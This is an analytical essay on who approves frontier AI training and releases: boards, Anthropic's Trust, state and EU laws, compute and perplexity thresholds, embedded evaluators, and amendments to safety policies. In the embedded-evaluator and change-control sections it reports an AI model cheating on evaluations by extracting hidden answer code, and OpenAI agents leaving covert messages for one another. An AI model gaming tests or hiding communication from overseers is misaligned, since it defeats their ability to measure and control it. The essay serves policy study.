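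Information also reaches directors informally, as it did in the hallway after the India test. Korbak and colleagues made this point in their October letter to the committee, arguing that safety staff "see risks before anyone else". If those staff are now afraid to speak, as the letter alleges, the SSC may have lost its earliest source of warnings, even though it can still formally demand reports.

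### Anthropic's board and its Trust

Anthropic divides oversight between its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives them the following powers.

| Power | Board | LTBT |
|---|---|---|
| To be told | Each risk report once executives have approved it; quarterly updates on alleged breaches of the policy | Each risk report once executives have approved it; regular briefings on training, tests and safeguards |
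| To be consulted | Choice of outside reviewers | Changes to the policy |
| To approve beforehand | Changes to the policy; risk reports that lean heavily on marginal risk | Choice of outside reviewers; risk reports that lean heavily on marginal risk |
| To reverse afterwards | None specified | None specified |

Most of the entries are about documents. The policy gives neither body a specific right to approve or halt a training run, an internal deployment or a release. Anthropic's directors can presumably still overrule the chief executive, as the directors of almost any company can. The trustees can't do this directly. Their main power is to elect directors who may later vote against a launch, which is a very slow way to stop one. In its 2023 description of the Trust, Anthropic planned for the number of directors the Trust elects to grow until they made up a majority of the board.

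It is also odd that the policy singles out marginal risk for approval by both bodies. If Anthropic were well ahead of its rivals, its models would be the most capable in the world, yet the two executives could approve the report alone, because Anthropic could hardly argue that its models add little to the danger from everyone else's. The policy does call for a strong safety argument, and a delay if necessary, when Anthropic is clearly in the lead with a highly capable model, but it leaves that judgement to the executives too.

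The Trust has stronger powers over information. Since 29 April 2026, the trustees have been able to request an outside review of a risk report, in public or in private. The same change gave them a say over the choice of reviewer and formally required regular briefings, according to Anthropic's log of updates. These powers partly make up for the Trust's lack of technical staff. Trustees who don't trust a summary can have experts read the original, and Anthropic can't pick a friendly reviewer without their agreement.

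Outside reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The directors and trustees may therefore finish considering the report, and Anthropic may release another model, before they see the outside comments. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the outside review completed before the board and the Trust consider the report, and says it may require this later. That would be an improvement, though it would mean waiting a month.

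OpenAI's committee has more power to stop a release, while Anthropic's Trust has a clearer right to find out whether a release should be stopped. Either company could adopt the other's stronger provision without much trouble.

The trustees look safer from removal than OpenAI's directors were in 2023. When Anthropic described the Trust that year, the trustees chose their own successors, but a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If that rule survived Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026, the Trust's security depends on who now holds the votes, and a very large group of investors who wanted faster releases could weaken the Trust.

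### Can part-time directors judge the risk?

Many people in the industry doubt that a board should approve technical decisions at all. Directors have other jobs. Kolter is a professor, and Christiano also advises a US government body that tests AI models. A director may have only a weekend to read about a model that hundreds of people have studied for months. The board's approval would probably add no safety but make everyone feel protected from blame, and executives may even take less care because the board will share the blame.

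Under its early policy, Anthropic expected its board to approve evaluations in advance. It dropped this in October 2024, explaining that its most accurate tests changed so often that board approval was impractical. That decision seems right, because directors shouldn't be choosing between two tests of a model's biology skills, and the testers would want a different test by the time the board had met.

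Directors don't need to repeat the technical work. They can ask who has checked it, whether anyone disagreed, what result would have led the team to stop, and what the company would give up by choosing a more cautious option. Asking these questions takes some technical knowledge, so it helps to have someone like Kolter or Christiano on the committee. There aren't many such people, and two rival companies have now drawn on Christiano, who was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust. Directors also need independence, which is easier for a part-time director with another income than for an executive whose career depends on the launch.

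If directors are slow to act, they are better suited to approving a release beforehand than to reversing it afterwards. When a committee needs ten days to examine a model before release, the company can usually wait, and the model does no harm to customers in the meantime. Ten days is far too long if the model is already out and helping criminals. OpenAI's 2023 framework got this backwards by giving executives the power to go ahead and part-time directors the job of stopping them.

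A ten-day wait for each of six releases a year could add up to 60 days, although the company can test and prepare the product during most of that time. A delay may also be dangerous, for instance when a new version fixes a security hole or helps defenders find flaws before attackers do. The board could agree beforehand that steps that only reduce access or repair a known fault don't need its approval.

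In an emergency, any employee could contact the committee chair, who could then hold any step for up to ten days without the other members' approval. The hold would lapse unless the rest of the committee confirmed it, so one director couldn't block a model indefinitely. Staff would also know whom to call.

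## Approval by governments, outside evaluators and rival companies

A board can hold back only its own company, and if it does, rivals may go ahead. Governments, outside evaluators and competitors have different interests from the company's, so they might refuse a step that everyone inside it wants to take. For now, they mostly receive information. As of December 2026, California, New York and the European Union don't require developers to get permission before training or releasing a frontier model.

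### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications). Its main duties fall on developers of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally. They have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

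New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows SB 53 closely, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing, which removed the ban. Even with the ban, the developer would have judged the risk itself, and a court could have disagreed only later.

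The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. Developers that follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, also submit a detailed report on each model, normally by the time of release.

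| Law | Trigger | When outsiders hear | Who accepts the risk | Can an outsider refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need $500 million in revenue | By release; usually quarterly for internal use | The developer | No |
| RAISE Act | Much the same | By release; 72 hours for incidents | The developer | No |
| EU AI Act and Code | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Within two weeks of reaching the trigger or foreseeing it; model report by release | The developer | Not beforehand, but the Commission can later restrict or recall a model |

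The Commission's power, which it has been able to use since August 2026, is the strongest of these. It can demand safeguards, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and order a model off the European market. But like a board's power to reverse a decision, it can't recall weights that others have already downloaded.

Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI itself assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, decides whether it is acceptable, and writes down why, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification might fail. The framework covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people, but neither the people who could be killed nor anyone representing them has a part in the decision.

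Disclosure can still change what a company does, because SB 53 obliges a large developer to follow its published framework. A company that promises board approval for its riskiest models would break the law by skipping the board. But the law also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague about who must approve what.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* described a voluntary federal review of new models in August 2026. The government had not published the details of the review.

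### Computing power as a trigger

All three laws use computing power because a developer can calculate it before a run begins. A rule based on it therefore isn't circular. Suppose a company has 50,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they do 2 × 10¹⁹ a second and reach 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days.

However, the rule can miss models it was meant to cover. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had typically guessed too high. If Anthropic counts operations as SB 53 does, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, those models are not "frontier models" under California law. Anthropic publishes risk reports anyway, but a rival that had never trained a model above the threshold could build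 an equally capable one and have no obligations to California under these rules.

Better algorithms will make this worse. If they triple efficiency each year, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. A few weeks later it will fall below the European threshold as well. Legislators can lower the threshold, and California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027. But a much lower threshold would also cover many ordinary models, whose developers would have to file unnecessary reports.

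The European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations as posing systemic risk if its abilities or reach justify it. This covers efficient but dangerous models, but only once somebody has noticed what they can do, which will usually be after training.

### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that accounts for better algorithms. It uses perplexity, which expresses how uncertain a model is about the next word in a text, so a lower value is better. (Models in fact predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) If *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next, its loss is the average of −ln *p*, and its perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss. A model that gives the right word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another has an average loss of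 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, which means it was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between four equally likely words.

In the proposal Kaplan describes, each developer would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone. A developer can measure perplexity throughout pretraining and stop just short of the limit, so it has to decide whether to cross before the increase happens. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing but thinks it is much better than computing power alone, because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computers more efficiently.

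The largest gap in perplexity, as in any measure of pretraining, is that it doesn't capture reinforcement learning (RL). Two companies could stop pretraining at the same limit, and one could then do ten times as much RL on hacking tasks as the other. Its model would be far more dangerous, even though the two official perplexities would match. OpenAI's answer is to use perplexity alongside other tests, which brings back the difficulties of testing.

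Companies would also have to measure perplexity on the same text, and, unlike on most benchmarks, a company close to a limit would want a bad score. If the shared text consisted of computer code, for example, a company could worsen its score by leaving some code out of pretraining and then teach it to the model later, and an outsider who saw only the perplexity figure wouldn't know.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea of successive limits in a post on 30 November. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the post did not settle where the first limit lies, what evidence would show that people can monitor a model well enough, who reviews that evidence, or who can require a pause. An approval scheme consists mostly of these decisions. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that OpenAI specified no role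 for government and no means of enforcement.

OpenAI may still support enforcement despite that omission. In September Lehane had asked Congress for mandatory rules based on capability, conceded that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules", and wanted governments to set shared standards for when development should slow or stop. OpenAI might think voluntary limits are what it can get in the meantime. But they would be fragile, because a company that stopped at a limit would lose ground to a rival that had secretly passed it, and no company could check a rival's figures without people inside the rival's offices.

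### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei's essay, published a few hours before OpenAI's post, puts the government in charge. Amodei proposes legislation with five elements, for companies at or near the frontier:

- A developer assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models and can block a release or an internal training run.
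- Outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's.
- A developer waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
- The government blocks the training or deployment of models that reach capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

In September Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. According to Parekh, Amodei now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, not just for going slowly. Amodei also wants the agency to follow a defined administrative process, so that officials can't stop a training run arbitrarily or in secret. Parekh calls the result "something close to a license to train" and considers it the most far-reaching idea in the essay.

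The last element could bring the circularity back, because before training there is no model that could have reached a threshold. The agency could base its decision on a forecast, or it could let the training run start and stop it partway. It could ask for a forecast when the company assesses risk at the start of training, but requiring the company to assess risk is weaker than requiring it to wait for the agency's answer. A law would have to specify whether the company may begin training before the agency finishes its review.

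The waiting period doesn't have this problem because it starts after training, when the company can compare the new model with the old one. As with Anthropic's voluntary wait, somebody still has to judge which models it applies to.

Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei, in September, hoped pacing might provide. The wait may be more useful for review. Sixty days is long enough for an agency to run its own tests and object before a model has sped up any research, whereas the 14 days that Anthropic has adopted for itself would be very tight. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the difference between the two figures as a sign of pressure from investors.

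### Objections to the two plans

Leading companies sometimes welcome regulation because it hurts smaller rivals more. A licence that costs $50 million a year takes 0.1% of revenue from a company earning $50 billion, but 10% from one earning $500 million. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. Confining the law to companies at the frontier protects most start-ups, but it does less for a challenger that has just caught up, which would face the full cost when it began to threaten the leaders.

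Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is suspicious of the same companies but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom, but asks why the industry should police itself, particularly when the proposal comes from the company that is winning. On this view, the remedy for regulatory capture is a stronger government role, with someone other than Anthropic writing the rules. That seems the better response, because a company's self-interest is a good reason to examine its draft closely but doesn't make licensing a bad idea.

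Competition with China is a harder objection. According to ABC News, Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If a 60-day wait causes about four months of delay in total, as Gould and Bostock estimate, and Chinese developers don't slow down, it would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead. Amodei thinks the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and wants tighter export controls to protect it. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Both could be right, because the lead could be long enough for a four-month delay but too short for a slowdown of many years.

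Antitrust law is mainly a problem for voluntary agreements between companies. American law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. A court could take a similar view of an agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their next models. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt limits individually, which is legally safer but gives each company less assurance about what the others will do. Under Amodei's plan, the companies would be obeying a statute, and antitrust law does not stop them from lobbying for one.

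In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree. It is also unclear whether officials could judge the evidence. Even METR, whose main work is measuring AI capabilities, finds the abilities relevant to AI research increasingly hard to measure, and a new agency would have to compete for the same few experts while paying government salaries.

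The agency would need less expertise if the company had to prove that its model was safe. To show that a model is dangerous, officials have to know almost as much as the people who built it. If they could refuse approval until convinced, they could ask for a better test or a licensed laboratory's opinion instead. The drawback is that officials would be too cautious, because they would lose their jobs if they approved a model that caused a disaster, while few people would blame them for delaying a useful model by a year.

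### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Outside evaluators could supply some of the missing expertise. Until recently they mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Testing the final model also reveals little about whether the company's monitors cover all uses of the model or how staff respond to an alert.

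On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Two of the resulting pilots differ considerably from an evaluation METR carried out that June.

| Evaluator | Access | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, June 2026 | Remote access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including its raw reasoning | Ability at software tasks | A summary, which OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve |
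| Apollo Research, from November | Six people working within OpenAI for four months, with "scoped" access | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls, in training, tests and internal use | Public reports, and the right to explain the conditions and limits of the work |
| Transluce, from November | Staff on site for six weeks | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Findings for the company and the public |

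In its June evaluation, METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its score depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. An approver who saw only the score would not have known this, and METR knew partly because it had access to the model's reasoning.

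Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to describe the limits of its evaluation as essential. If OpenAI refuses access to a training run, Apollo may be unable to say whether the run was safe, but it can still report that it didn't see the run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also sets out the conditions under which Transluce's staff will work.

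In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that the pilots fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised in September. Someone with scoped access can examine what the company has agreed to show, whereas an employee might come across a secret message board by accident, as OpenAI's staff did before the Hugging Face break-in.

Neither kind of access gives evaluators a veto. An evaluator who thinks a run is dangerous can tell OpenAI's staff and may later tell the public, but the company's leadership decides whether the run continues. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions. Publication is also slow. If an evaluator finds a problem in week two and publishes it in week eight, a six-week run may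 already be over.

OpenAI could give the findings more weight without handing the decision to outsiders. A written objection from an evaluator could pause the step until the board's safety committee had answered it. The evaluators would need some protection, because a company that dislikes objections can decline to renew a four-month pilot. Amodei's proposal to require embedded evaluators by law would help, provided the company couldn't choose the most agreeable ones.

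### Approving a range of changes in advance

After the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a medical device, the manufacturer may want to retrain the device's software every few months, and a full application each time would take too long. A 2022 change in the law allows the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device.

The plan has three parts. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, such as retraining a heart-scan program on images from a new type of scanner. It explains how it will make and test each change, including the data it will use and the score the new version must reach. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again. If a new version fails its test, the manufacturer shouldn't introduce it.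 A significant change outside the plan, such as using the program to diagnose a different disease, generally requires a new application.

A regulator could treat frontier models in the same way. It might approve a year of training runs up to a certain score on agreed tests, with named tools, no internet access and a fixed testing procedure. The company could work quickly within those limits but would have to apply again before exceeding them. A board could attach similar limits to its approval of a single run, but the regulator's approval would cover a series of runs and fix the tests in advance.

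The comparison has the same weakness as the one with Boeing, because a manufacturer chooses each change to a heart-scan program, while nobody chooses everything a frontier model learns. So the scheme seems to depend on whether developers can predict how capable their models will be.

Forecasts of AI capability have a mixed record. Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6, using its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The line rose by about 13.6 points a year. It predicted the next model, Opus 4.7, very well, to within about one point. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, equivalent to about five months of progress at the old rate. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration it found to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. A plan written before that technique existed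 would probably have set its expected range too low.

Setting the range too low is tolerable, because the plan depends less on an accurate forecast than on the company noticing when a model crosses the boundary. Suppose the regulator approves models up to 5 points above the forecast, and forecast errors are normally distributed around zero. About 11% of runs will need a new application if the standard deviation is 4 points, and about 27% if it is 8 points. Poor forecasts therefore mean more paperwork and more interrupted runs, but any model that exceeds the range will still be reviewed, as long as the company tests often and pauses at the boundary.

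Changes that the agreed tests don't measure are harder to handle. For example, OpenAI's agents began leaving one another messages, which could happen without a change in any benchmark score. A plan for AI would therefore need to limit behaviour as well as scores, but the regulator could list only the kinds of behaviour that someone had already thought of.

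## Who may change the thresholds

The FDA's plans work because a manufacturer can't change the limits of its own approval, whereas an AI company wrote the thresholds in its safety policy and can rewrite them.

Whoever can change a threshold can also decide who approves a model. Suppose a company's board must approve any model that scores 100 or more on a set of tests, and a new model scores 104. If the chief executive raises the threshold to 110, the research team can approve the model alone, and the board loses the decision though no one overruled it. Removing the category of risk that the tests measure from the policy would have the same effect. The power to amend the policy is therefore the highest authority in any approval scheme, because whoever holds it determines how much authority every other approver has.

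### The rules for changing the rules

Anthropic's board approves changes to the company's policy. It must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can object to changes but can't block them. Anthropic has to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect, so the company can announce a looser rule and start using it the same day. It published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them after 23 February 2026.

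At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can recommend changes to the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI's leadership decides, so the person who approves the riskiest models can also approve changes to the rules about them. The framework does not commit OpenAI to giving the public advance notice of changes.

OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general restrict changes to its mission and governance guidelines. According to Not For Private Gain, the company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change either, and the nonprofit must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of mission. These rules don't mention the Preparedness Framework, so the attorneys general may not get notice before OpenAI changes what counts as a Critical model. The Safety and Security Committee's right of approval may well cover a rewrite of the framework, but the contract that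 defines that right isn't public.

### Anthropic's changes before 2026

Anthropic's first policy required a full round of tests every three months. In 2024 the company finished one round three days late. That October it extended the interval to six months, explaining that the short deadline had led staff to rush. It also dropped its sixfold safety buffer.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models that needed the level below. It argued that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. Less than two months later it had a model that needed ASL-3 protections, and the old promise would have required it to have the tests for ASL-4 ready.

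On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote about ASL-3 security, which protects a model's weights from theft. The earlier footnote exempted the company from having to stop "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very skilled employees under the control of a foreign government. The amendment extended the exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic applied the ASL-3 standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

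Anthropic explained the change by saying it was concerned about many people using an unguarded model to make weapons, and that those people were more likely to trick the model into answering than to steal it. Few employees could steal the weights, so employees added little to this risk. This argument is plausible, but a single employee who stole the weights and published them would also give many people an unguarded model.

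Some people at Anthropic had thought the same standard meant stopping even skilled colleagues with authorised access to the weights. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of the policy, later said this was unrealistic in the time available. Both points may be true, but only the first, that insiders barely matter, would mean the old rule was wrong. If Anthropic couldn't stop insiders in time, the rule may have been right, and the company wasn't ready to release the model under it.

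### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's policy has always let the company loosen its restrictions in response to careless competitors, and Williams and Freund trace how this exception has grown. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to prevent it. The 2024 version extended it to cases where any developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic had loosened its restrictions on those grounds, it would have had to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

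Under earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic began with demanding safeguards and could lower them if others were careless. Under version 3.0, it begins with the safeguards it already has and promises stronger ones only if its competitors have them or if it is clearly in the lead. For instance, security that could keep out hackers working for a government went from a company commitment to a recommendation for the industry.

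The stronger promises also depend on evidence that Anthropic may not be able to get. One applies if Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with a comparable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Suppose there are three such competitors, all of which can show this, and Anthropic has a 60% chance of getting strong evidence about each. If the chances are independent, it has only a 22% chance (0.6³) of getting strong evidence about all three. Otherwise the promise won't apply, even though all three can show that the risk is contained.

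In the second of two posts called *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that the list of scenarios leaves out the most likely one, in which a close competitor has weaker safeguards. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in cases the list doesn't cover, but it doesn't promise one.

Version 3.0 also removed AI R&D-4, the lower of two thresholds for automating AI research, and with it the promise to write an "affirmative case" for any model that crossed it. This change attracted less attention, though it came 14 days after the finding on Opus 4.6. Staff had been discussing a new policy since early 2025, so Opus 4.6 probably didn't prompt the change. But a company that wanted to avoid an awkward finding could have made the same change.

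Some later amendments made the policy stricter. Version 3.0's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covered damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The current text covers damage comparable to COVID-19, so a model can cross this threshold more easily.

In July 2026, Anthropic revised the remaining threshold for automating AI research. The threshold now requires AI progress to speed up overall, so a model that only keeps progress from slowing down doesn't count. The August risk report assessed Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July, a week after this change. The change probably didn't affect the finding, because Anthropic's progress was clearly speeding up. The same amendment let Anthropic limit access to the unredacted reports to as few as 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could read them.

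### OpenAI's clause about competitors

OpenAI's framework also lets the company lower its own requirements in a field if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

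OpenAI's conditions for lowering its safeguards are sensible, particularly the public announcement, but they may not limit it much. If safeguards were scored, and OpenAI had 80 and a careless competitor 40, OpenAI could drop to 41 and still be more protective. If the competitor then fell to 20, OpenAI could drop to 21. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met, and the more dangerous the competitor makes the world, the less risk OpenAI's own model will seem to add.

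OpenAI may not need the clause. Under the framework, SAG should consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including the safeguards that other companies use, when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. SAG could therefore accept weaker safeguards because of a competitor as part of an ordinary decision. It is unclear whether OpenAI would then have to announce anything.

### The missing rules for Critical models

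OpenAI's 2025 framework did not specify safeguards for Critical models, and the company expected to update it before any model reached that level. It had not done so when it designated Astra as Critical in September 2026. Constantin reports that the company had begun rewriting the framework that August because most of it dates from 2023 and it no longer fitted OpenAI's systems.

Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising Astra's safeguards instead of taking them from a standard it had already written. OpenAI could answer that any standard written in 2025 would have been a guess, and that it specified the safeguards in time even if it didn't put them in the framework. But it could have written a provisional standard. The 2025 framework already listed restricted permissions and close monitoring as possible safeguards against a misaligned model, and OpenAI used both for Astra.

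Whoever fills in a blank standard has a lot of power. If the company writes the standard when a finished model is already awaiting approval, it can set the requirements to match whatever it has already built, so writing the standard and approving the model become the same decision.

The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026, did not fill the gap. It is narrower than the Preparedness Framework, and Not For Private Gain lists several promises that the newer framework lacks. It does not require OpenAI to stop development at Critical, and it does not make SAG responsible for judging thresholds and safeguards. It says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input on its tests.

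Not For Private Gain describes this as walking back the earlier commitments, which seems too strong because the Preparedness Framework remained in force. The more serious concern is that California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the governance framework, while promises that appear only in the Preparedness Framework are easier to change or ignore. Anthropic also covers its legal duties in a separate document.

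### Was Anthropic right to drop its promises?

Karnofsky's defence of version 3.0 starts from the fact that the early rules were partly guesses. Anthropic wrote them by asking what safeguards would make the risk low, without knowing whether a company could build them. This worked well for ASL-3, where many teams had to cooperate to make the models hard to trick. Karnofsky doubts they would have managed it without a rule. For later levels, nobody knew how to protect the weights from the best government hackers without halting development, possibly for years. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research institute, which describes the highest level of such security as "currently not possible".

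The thresholds also turned out to be vaguer than Anthropic had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low. But a long laboratory trial didn't establish that the risk was high, and by the time such a trial ends, Anthropic has more capable models. Karnofsky expects this uncertainty to last a long time. He thinks a company that paused during it would look alarmist and that its competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity. If the most careful company then fell behind, a lone pause might not reduce the overall risk.

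Karnofsky also argues that severe rules distort the findings that trigger them. If a finding would force the company to stop for years, everyone involved is under pressure to conclude that the model is below the threshold. Karnofsky felt this pressure but did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable finding.

Requiring lighter safeguards can prevent more harm than requiring a pause if the company is more willing to admit that it has crossed a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause would prevent 100 units of harm per crossing, but the company would admit to only one crossing in ten. Lighter safeguards would prevent 30 units, and the company would admit to eight crossings in ten. The lighter rule would then prevent an average of 24 units per crossing, compared with 10 for the pause.

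In the first of the two posts, Mowshowitz accepts that a rigid pause might have been a mistake but argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, reports that employees said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some people decided whether to support Anthropic or work there partly on this understanding.

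The policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise it, and Hubinger maintains that the comment was about where the thresholds were, not whether they could change. But Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers version 3.0, agrees that the company and many of its staff made the commitments sound much firmer than they were and deserve criticism for it.

Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance, when it could have waited until the old rule got in the way of a release. He thinks the change still gives other companies and governments less reason to believe the next promise. He also notes that the 2024 clause applied only if a competitor had crossed a threshold or was about to, and if Anthropic would add little to the risk. Version 3.0 allows Anthropic to be the first to cross a threshold.

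Williams and Freund consider two alternatives to what Anthropic did. It could have kept the promise and paused, at the risk of falling behind. Or it could have kept the promise and used the clause about competitors when the time came, but that would have tempted it to argue that it was adding little risk even when it wasn't. They prefer Anthropic's decision to drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. Their main worry about other companies is that they will copy the looser promises without the extra reporting. They also think that if the real problem is competition, Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation. Amodei's plan of November 2026 partly answers that objection.

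Karnofsky and Mowshowitz mostly answer different questions. Karnofsky explains why the new policy is better than the old one, and Mowshowitz explains what Anthropic owed to people who had believed the old one. Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable, that Anthropic was right to abandon it, and that people should still hold the company to account for breaking its promise. This seems the fairest view, because if a company can break its word without consequence whenever it has a good argument, outsiders can learn very little from its next safety policy about what it will do.

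### Correcting a rule or escaping it

A company can nearly always find a respectable reason to change a rule, so the stated reason doesn't reveal much. It is more useful to ask what the company would soon have had to give up under the old rule and what rule replaced it.

| Change | What the old rule was about to cost | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: Anthropic tests every six months instead of three | More frequent tests, soon after a missed deadline | More thorough tests, according to Anthropic |
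| May 2025: Anthropic excludes more insiders from ASL-3 | Possibly a delay to Opus 4, eight days before its release | Nothing |
| February 2026: Anthropic removes AI R&D-4 | An affirmative case, if Opus 4.6 or a later model crossed it | Regular risk reports, which may cover some of the same ground |
| July 2026: Anthropic redefines its threshold for AI research | Probably nothing | A more precise definition |
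| August 2026: OpenAI starts to rewrite its framework | A halt to Astra's development, if it was Critical | New safeguards, which OpenAI chose while Astra was waiting |

The changes of October 2024 and July 2026 look like corrections. The one in May 2025 looks most like an escape, although Anthropic might have reached the same view of insiders even with no release coming up. The removal of AI R&D-4 had features of both. OpenAI was completing an unfinished rule rather than loosening an existing one, but it had the same reason to be lenient.

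Outsiders can't determine what motivated any of these changes. Rules limiting how companies can change thresholds should therefore work whether a company is correcting a mistake or trying to avoid a constraint.

### How to limit amendments

Even Karnofsky would like some friction when Anthropic revises its policy, though less than version 3.0 faced. Mowshowitz would take the word "commitment" more seriously if the company had to follow a slower and clearer procedure to change one. Both want some friction, but they disagree about how much.

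One option is to make looser rules take effect only after a delay, while letting stricter rules apply at once. With a 90-day delay, Anthropic's change of May 2025 would have started to apply on 12 August, and Anthropic would have had to defend Opus 4 against more kinds of insider or hold it back for up to 82 days. The delay would also have to cover changes to the delay itself. Otherwise, the company could abolish it and loosen a threshold the next day.

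A delay won't stop a company that plans ahead. Anthropic's staff worked on version 3.0 for about a year, so another 90 days would have made little difference to the company. But critics would have had until 25 May to respond, and the AI R&D-4 threshold would have applied to every model Anthropic released in the meantime.

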